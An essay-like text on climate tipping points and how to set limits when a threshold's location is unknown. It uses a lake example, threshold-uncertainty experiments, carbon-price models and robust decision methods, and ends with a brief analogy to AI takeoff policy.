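In the popular idea, a tipping point is a sudden change that sustains itself. The loss of an ice sheet sustains itself but takes centuries or millennia. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice is neither sudden nor self-sustaining, since the ice area shrinks in step with warming. Researchers now also apply the term to migration, food waste and sales of electric cars. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* gives similar examples from physics, where water freezes abruptly but reversibly, and a metal cooled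 below its critical temperature becomes magnetic gradually.

The range for the overturning circulation's threshold, 1.4 to 8.0 °C, may be wide because scientists have not yet found the threshold, or because there is none to find. In at least some global climate models, the circulation sometimes collapses and sometimes does not under identical greenhouse gas emissions, because of chance variations within the model. If the real circulation behaves this way, research could not find a tipping temperature, only a probability of collapse that changes with warming. Kopp and colleagues accept that such a system can have two stable states, but deny that it has a critical point that can be defined by the amount of warming.

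They draw on social science to question whether the language prompts action, since people respond to threats that seem certain and close. Policies tend to change after visible disasters, but nobody will see the West Antarctic ice sheet pass its threshold. They acknowledge that the direct evidence is thin. A British survey found that people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and were more doubtful that society could respond to them. An experiment that gave people either a gradual or an abrupt account of climate change found no significant difference in how controllable they thought it was, which suggests the abrupt account didn't help but did no measurable harm.

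Kopp and colleagues' strongest argument is about targets. If scientists knew that several systems would collapse at exactly 1.50 °C, governments might be justified in taking extreme measures to stay at 1.49 °C, including spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The thresholds are too uncertain to justify this. Kopp also told Grist that people may stop listening if they think scientists promised a catastrophe at 1.5 °C and nothing visible happens. Kopp and colleagues would keep the Paris targets as benchmarks for limiting cumulative harm, and would speak of "potential surprises" instead of tipping points. Their co-author Elisabeth Gilmore said that 1.45 °C is bad and 1.55 °C is worse (Golugula 2024, *Scientists Question the Use of “Tipping Point” Metaphor in Climate Change Discussions*).

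Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, who did much to bring the concept of tipping points into climate science, told Grist that the paper misrepresented efforts to clarify the term and that readers could wrongly conclude that tipping points do not exist. He also said that, in his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks.

Lenton and others have since answered critics of the concept more fully. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) reserve "tipping point" for changes with three properties: feedbacks that sustain the change, a threshold, and persistence, which in the fold equation is hysteresis. This definition excludes gradual warming and may exclude Arctic sea ice, so they concede some of the critics' examples. They still count ice sheet collapse as a tipping point by calling it abrupt if it is fast compared with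 the time the ice took to form.

They also replace the single threshold with a surface. The Amazon's threshold depends on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire as well as deforestation, so the forest might survive the loss of half its trees under some conditions and collapse after losing a fifth under others. This is a good answer to the complaint that threshold estimates vary, and it gives governments more options, since Brazil can reduce deforestation even if the world fails to limit warming. It does not explain why a model collapses in one run and survives in another with the same emissions. Abrams and colleagues explain that with a different mechanism, tipping caused by random fluctuations. If chance decides whether a system tips, the useful result is a curve of risk against warming, which is close to what Kopp and colleagues wanted.

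The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, written by 160 authors and led from Exeter, argues from precaution. Milkoreit and Willcock, who led its governance section, hold that uncertainty about a threshold strengthens the case for early action, because a tipped system may not recover for centuries. They want governments to keep peak warming as close to 1.5 °C as possible and any overshoot short, and they say that every additional 0.1 °C raises the risk. Gilmore would agree that it does. The two camps recommend much the same cuts in emissions and differ mainly over which words will bring them about, but neither has much evidence on that question.

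*Global Tipping Points* says in its summary that every fraction of a degree matters, but it still presents 1.5 °C as a cliff edge when it says that overshooting it "puts the world in a danger zone". The summary also says that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point at 1.4 °C, so for reefs the danger zone began below the target. The previous edition, from 2023, had acknowledged that overwhelming fear of tipping points may paralyse people.

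Precaution is a good reason to limit warming even if nobody can locate the thresholds, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be. If the risk rises with every tenth of a degree, the argument for stopping is just as valid at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7 °C. The choice of limit has to depend on something else, such as the cost of avoiding the next tenth of a degree and what enough governments will agree to.

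## Deciding when the threshold's location is unknown

If nobody knows where a threshold lies, the best limit depends largely on what each further cut costs. In an invented example, farms around a lake release 10 tonnes of phosphorus a year. If releases exceed some unknown level, the lake turns permanently murky, which would cost the region €100 million. Cutting releases by x tonnes costs €x² million, so the first tonne costs €1 million and the tenth costs €19 million.

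### A known threshold and an unknown one

Suppose scientists know that the threshold is at 6 tonnes. The expected loss is then zero up to 6 tonnes and €100 million above that. The farms should cut exactly 4 tonnes, at a cost of €16 million, because a smaller cut would lose the lake and a larger one would cost more without reducing the expected loss.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 10 tonnes. The average is still 6, but the expected loss now rises in a straight line across the range, because each extra tonne raises the chance of collapse by 12.5 percentage points and the expected loss by €12.5 million. The farms should keep cutting until the next cut would cost more than the expected loss it prevents, which happens at 3.75 tonnes. They would pay about €39 million and accept a 22 per cent chance of losing the lake.

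| Cost of cutting x tonnes (€ million) | Best limit if the threshold is at 6 (tonnes) | Best limit if it is anywhere from 2 to 10 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5x² | 6 | 2 |
| x² | 6 | 3.75 |
| 2x² | 6 | 6.9 |

Doubling or halving costs doesn't change the best limit when the threshold is known, but it moves the limit across more than half of the range when the threshold is unknown. A narrow range has almost the same effect as a known threshold. If the scientists can place the threshold between 5 and 7 tonnes, each tonne in that range adds €50 million to the expected loss, and the best limit is 5 tonnes at all three costs.

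More uncertainty about the threshold can raise or lower the risk of collapse. At 4 tonnes, moving from the narrow range to the wide one raises the lake's chance of collapse from zero to 25 per cent, but at 8 tonnes it lowers the chance from 100 to 75 per cent. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, show that greater uncertainty about warming always raises expected damage if the damage curve is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as warming increases. The curve for a single threshold with fixed damage isn't convex, because it is flat again beyond the threshold.

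Scientists can rarely rule out every value outside their estimated range. Suppose they are 80 per cent sure that the threshold lies between 5 and 7 tonnes, but give a 20 per cent chance to its lying anywhere from 0 to 10. This is a crude fat tail, meaning that values far from the centre keep a substantial probability. A limit of 5 tonnes now leaves a 10 per cent chance of collapse. Each further tonne cut reduces the expected loss by only €2 million and costs more than €10 million, so 5 is still the best limit. But if the collapse would cost €1 billion, each further tonne cut reduces the expected loss by €20 million, and the best policy is to ban phosphorus altogether. The best policy then depends on the tail, which is the part of the range that the scientists know least about.

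Whether a collapse is permanent matters just as much. If the lake recovered soon after releases fell, a collapse might cost only €10 million. With the threshold anywhere from 2 to 10 tonnes, the farms should then cut releases by about 0.6 tonnes and find the threshold by crossing it. If a collapse is permanent, they have to locate the threshold some other way. Farms that knew the location before deciding would pay €21 million on average, instead of an expected total of €61 million, so a study that found it would be worth up to €40 million.

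Whether to wait for a study to locate the threshold depends on whether its results would arrive before the system tips. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches this conclusion for climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and tipping is fast.

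### What happens when several parties share the cost

The farms in the example act as one, but governments don't, because each pays for its own cuts while all of them share the benefit. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how this changes the outcome by having 400 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. The students did not know that the game was about climate.

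Each player could buy 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions. Where the threshold was uncertain, it was set by spinning a wheel after everyone had bought their chips.

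| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player (€) | Average target proposed | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | 10–20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 10–20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Uncertainty about the threshold made players propose more and buy half as much.

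The incentives explain this. If the threshold is 150 and the others buy 135 chips, the last player can pay €6 for 15 chips and avoid a €15 loss. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 and gets back €0.20 on average, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 that every chip pays each player. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group should buy it, but whoever buys it loses €0.80 on average.

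By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with five ranges centred on 150 in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Range (chips) | Players who bought at least what they pledged (%) | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
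|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 98 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 80 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 55 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 46 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 18 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the 140–160 version, every group lost. Cooperation broke down once uncertainty passed a threshold, close to the one the theory predicted.

That line depends on the stakes, though. With a loss of €100 instead of €15, the same formula would put it at 105 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough for cooperation to sustain itself. The experiments therefore show that cooperation breaks down under uncertainty when the loss is modest compared with the cost of preventing it. Laboratory experiments can't settle whether a collapse of the Atlantic overturning is modest in that sense for a finance minister with an election in two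 years.

The result is less stark in a repeated game. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed over ten rounds. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, against 42 per cent when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 made no difference (38 per cent). Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61 per cent, but with ten groups per version the improvement was not statistically significant. Only two of those ten groups contributed the $132 that would guarantee safety, or $22 a player.

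The players in all these games at least knew the odds. In a related experiment, cooperation fell most when players did not know the odds, and governments usually don't know them either.

### Should officials publish a number they don't have?

The experiments seem to offer an argument for false precision. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and an official announces that it is 150. If the players believe the official, they will buy about 150 chips and have an even chance of escaping. When players were told the true range, nine groups in ten had no chance of escaping.

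The trick has several weaknesses. The best total for the group was 200, but a group that has bought 150 because of the announcement will think it is safe. Governments also have their own scientists, so they would soon find out. And when the world tried something similar, it didn't work well. The Copenhagen Accord called 2 °C "the scientific view", but Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the cuts countries pledged under it virtually guaranteed that they would miss the target.

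They recommend changing the incentives instead. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restrict trade with countries that stay outside it. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains by letting others do the work, it will join whether or not anyone can locate a threshold. Governments can also agree on a limit and say openly that they chose it, which gives them most of the benefit of a clear line without claiming that it marks a natural threshold.

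### Putting a price on an uncertain threshold

Economists usually express the danger of warming as the social cost of carbon, the value today of all the future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Many calculate it with DICE, William Nordhaus's model, which combines simple representations of the economy and the climate. In its standard form, damage rises smoothly with temperature.

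Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, added three tipping points. One makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide, another halves the rate at which carbon leaves the air, and the third makes damage rise faster with temperature. They saw no scientific reason to prefer one temperature to a similar one, so they made each threshold equally likely to lie anywhere between the present temperature and an upper bound of 7.8 °C. The chance of crossing one threshold during the next step of warming is

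(next temperature − present temperature) / (7.8 − present temperature)

Each step of warming without a collapse rules out the temperatures already passed, so the threshold is more likely to lie in each step that remains. The chance of crossing a given threshold is 1.6 per cent between 1.4 and 1.5 °C, and 2.0 per cent between 2.9 and 3.0 °C. The formula also assumes that a collapse is visible immediately, but an ice sheet could be past its threshold for centuries before anyone was sure.

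The three tipping points raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $6 to $11 a tonne and lowered the best peak temperature from nearly 4 °C to just under 3 °C. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), adds that the tipping points raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 per cent. Lemoine and Traeger chose the upper bound so that the first collapse would come, on average, at 2.5 °C. They justified this partly by its consistency with the political limit of 2 °C, so the model gives that limit no independent support.

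Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, reached a much higher figure, $116 a tonne. They included five tipping elements, with likelihoods from the expert survey by Kriegler and colleagues. DICE uses one number for both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Cai and colleagues used separate numbers, which fits stock market data better.

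| Treatment of risk | No tipping points ($ per tonne) | Five tipping elements ($ per tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| As in DICE | 15 | 28 |
| Separated | 36 | 116 |

Under the usual treatment of risk, tipping roughly doubles the carbon price, as Lemoine and Traeger also found. Most of the gap between the two studies comes from how they treat risk. Links between the tipping elements raise the price only from $109 to $116. The price usually falls once an element has tipped, because nobody can prevent that collapse any longer. Greenland is an exception, since its melting makes a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation more likely.

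Cai and colleagues assumed that each collapse permanently lowers world output by 5 to 15 per cent, which they call the "most problematic and debatable" of their inputs. The price ranges from $50 to $166, depending on the damages and the speed of collapse assumed. When the study appeared, the climate scientist Robert Kopp cautioned that scientists were still working out how costly the collapses would be, according to Undark (2016).

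The studies also differ on the risk of staying warm. Lemoine and Traeger assume that a temperature that has stopped rising brings no new risk. Cai and colleagues use a framework, described in Cai (2025), *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, in which every year above a minimum temperature carries a new chance of collapse. A chance of 0.3 per cent a year would add up to 26 per cent over a century. For a government that plans to overshoot its target and come back, only the peak temperature matters under the first assumption, while the duration of the overshoot also matters under the second. The fold equation supports the second assumption more than the first, though for a different reason, which is that a slow element may not have finished tipping. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* puts the risk of tipping by 2300 under current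 policies at 45 per cent, even if temperatures later fall back below 1.5 °C.

Later estimates have not converged. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, rebuilt the tipping components of earlier studies in one model. Eight tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25 per cent, from $52 to $65. Across all the uncertainties they tried, the average increase was 43 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from roughly zero to 186 per cent. The cost at least doubled in about one run in ten. A slowdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation lowered the cost slightly because it spares some countries harmful warming.

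Keen, Lenton and colleagues, in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, objected to one such result, the estimate that tipping points would cut consumption by only 1.4 per cent at 6 °C of warming, a level the Earth last reached about 40 million years ago. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, answered that the figure covers only the extra damage from tipping, not all the damage at 6 °C, and that they had called their numbers probable underestimates. They also noted that the social cost of carbon becomes almost 100 times as high if warming slows economic growth instead of lowering output once. They think the latest evidence is against damage falling purely on growth, but a model whose results depend that much on one assumption is a weak basis for a precise carbon price.

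### Pindyck's objection

The economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, calls such models "close to useless" for policy. He argues that their makers choose influential inputs such as the discount rate arbitrarily, invent the damage curve, and can say nothing about the catastrophes that matter most. The discount rate alone can outweigh the other inputs. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, a statistical study of published estimates, finds that discounting future people's welfare by one more percentage point a year lowers the estimated cost by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

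A common defence is to run a Monte Carlo ensemble over the unknown inputs. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argues that this "would buy us nothing". The lake example partly supports his view. The farms' 22 per cent risk of collapse comes entirely from the assumption that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 10 tonnes, and no number of runs would test that assumption.

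Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, defend the models on practical grounds. They argue that American regulators need a number to evaluate their rules, and that leaving it out amounts to using zero. Their earlier paper, *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (2015), compares the models with five alternatives, including expert judgment, and finds that each alternative fails several tests, such as whether the number would survive a court challenge that it was "arbitrary and capricious". Pindyck prefers a simpler method that concentrates on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. He later asked hundreds of economists and climate scientists for such estimates, an approach that avoids complex models but still relies on guesses.

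Pindyck's criticism is fair when the models are used to produce a single price, because published estimates of how much tipping adds to that price run from a quarter to several hundred per cent. But the models can also show which assumptions produce which price, and expert opinion can't. A survey could not have shown that, in the work of Cai and colleagues, the treatment of risk matters more than the five tipping elements.

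The calculation can also start with a policy and work back to the threshold it implies. In a 2024 paper on the latest version of DICE, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Lint Barrage and Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon at $50 under the policy that best balances costs and benefits, and at $76 if warming must stay below 2 °C. They explain that a strict limit works like a damage curve with a sharp kink at that temperature. A government that adopts the limit is therefore acting as if it believed in a threshold at 2 °C, and the model can at least estimate the cost of acting on that belief.

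### Choosing without a single probability

Some methods avoid or postpone guessing the probabilities. The simplest is a safety margin. In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed a limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the safe end of the 350 to 550 range in which they thought the polar ice sheets had tipped in the past. The air already holds more than 420, and a safety margin doesn't determine how much a government should spend to get back to the limit. For the lake, the safe end is 2 tonnes and costs €64 million, only slightly more than the expected total of €61 million under the best policy. If cuts cost twice as much, the safe end costs €128 million, more than the lake is worth.

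Robust decision making compares policies across many possible futures without first deciding how likely each one is. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research institute RAND set it out in 2003. Analysts run each policy through the futures, find those where it does badly, and describe what they have in common. They then change the policy or choose between the remaining candidates. They often measure failure by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best choice for that future. The table shows regret for the lake with three possible thresholds.

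| Limit (tonnes) | Cost if threshold is 3 (€ million) | If 6 | If 9 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
| 5 | 125 | 25 | 25 | 58 | 76 |
| 8 | 104 | 104 | 4 | 71 | 88 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Minimising expected cost with equal odds gives a limit of 5 tonnes, while minimising the largest regret gives a limit of 2. The farms can reject having no limit without agreeing on any probabilities, because a limit of 2 is cheaper wherever the threshold lies. A limit of 8 is the cheapest choice if the threshold is at 9, but it beats the others on average only if the chance of a threshold at 9 is above 40 per cent and the chance of one at 6 is below 21 per cent. If the experts reject that combination, the choice is between 2 and 5, and a limit of 2 costs less on average only if the chance that the threshold lies below 5 tonnes is more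 than 39 per cent. Experts may be able to judge whether it is, even if they could never say where the threshold is.

Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the plans of a water agency in southern California. They found that the agency's plan failed mainly when much drier weather, a larger loss of imported water and less seepage of rain into the ground occurred together. Planners could then watch for those conditions. The method still depends on which futures the analysts include. If they leave out a threshold at 1 tonne, no policy will fail there in the simulations, and the comparison will hold only within the models.

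A rule tied to warning signs would let the farms begin with a limit of 5 tonnes and tighten it to 2 if the lake started to recover more slowly from algal blooms. If the sign is reliable and early, this spares the farms the stricter limit until it is needed. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that climate signs will be either, since a warning may never come, may be false, or may come too late to do much except adapt or try to cool the planet artificially. A warning is useful if it leaves enough time to respond. Hospital admissions did not do so in Britain in March 2020, when officials thought they had weeks more than they did. A warning sign for Greenland might more easily leave enough time, if it were reliable.

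### How much precaution is too much

The precautionary principle covers cases in which people cannot agree on the odds. In the version that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rule is modest because it covers only cost-effective measures. Stronger versions would forbid anything that might cause a catastrophe.

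The objection to the strong versions is that they can justify almost anything. In the lake example, a 20 per cent tail and a loss of €1 billion led to a complete ban. A 2 per cent tail and €10 billion give the same result, and so do 0.2 per cent and €100 billion. Nobody can measure the difference between those small probabilities, so the decision depends on how large a disaster someone imagines. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that if the probability of disasters falls slowly enough as they get worse, the expected loss is infinite. Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions, such as that losing the last scrap of consumption is infinitely bad.

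Expected-value reasoning can therefore also lead to extreme precaution if the potential losses are large enough. A better way to guard against this is to apply the precautionary principle to the risks of acting as well as the risks of not acting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation has dangers of its own. For example, a government that sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to stay below a suspected threshold would risk a different catastrophe. Cai and colleagues add that societies face several possible disasters at once, including pandemics. This should make them willing to pay more to prevent any one of them, but not necessarily to prevent them all.

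For climate, the two approaches may recommend similar policies. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) note in *Climate tipping points* that cost-benefit studies recommended limiting warming to about 3 °C partly because they assumed that tipping was very unlikely. If tipping is likely, they argue, the same simple models support a limit of 1.5 °C. Their argument depends on a higher probability of tipping, which evidence can support or undermine, and does not require infinite losses.

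### The cost of being wrong in each direction

Suppose the farmers know that a threshold would be at 6 tonnes, but don't know whether the lake has one. Cutting 4 tonnes costs €16 million either way. If there is no threshold, they waste that money. If there is one and they don't cut, they lose €100 million. Cutting is cheaper on average whenever the probability of a threshold exceeds 16 per cent, which is the cost of cutting divided by the loss it prevents.

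A rough model is enough when every plausible estimate falls on the same side of that break-even figure. If one expert thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the threshold is real and another thinks there is a 90 per cent chance, they still agree about what to do. If the cuts cost €60 million, the break-even figure would lie between their estimates, and a better model would be worth paying for. When Bdolach and colleagues changed the inputs, the share of climate runs in which something tips by 2 °C rose from 61 to 95 per cent. Even if those shares were real probabilities, the change would matter only for a decision whose break-even figure lies between them.

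The foot-and-mouth cull also had a break-even point. Only about one in six of the neighbouring farms would have caught the disease, so the cull reduced losses only if that one farm would have caused, directly or through others, more than five further farms to lose their animals. In the later simulations, that was plausible in Devon but not in Surrey.

An earlier British lockdown would have saved an estimated 23,000 lives, with a range of about 10,000 to 33,000. A minister who thinks saving 10,000 lives justifies another week of restrictions can decide without a more exact figure, but one who would act only to save 20,000 needs one.

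For AI, the same calculation gives different answers for different measures. Requiring companies to report how much AI speeds up their research would waste some staff time if takeoff models are wrong about a runaway, so even a small chance of a runaway justifies it. Tadepalli's finding that about half of simulated draws explode is not the probability of a runaway, but the true probability would have to be very far below one half to change that decision. A long international pause would delay medical and economic benefits and might fail if one country defected, so its break-even probability is higher. The takeoff models cannot supply that probability because they include neither these drawbacks nor the size of the loss that a pause would prevent.
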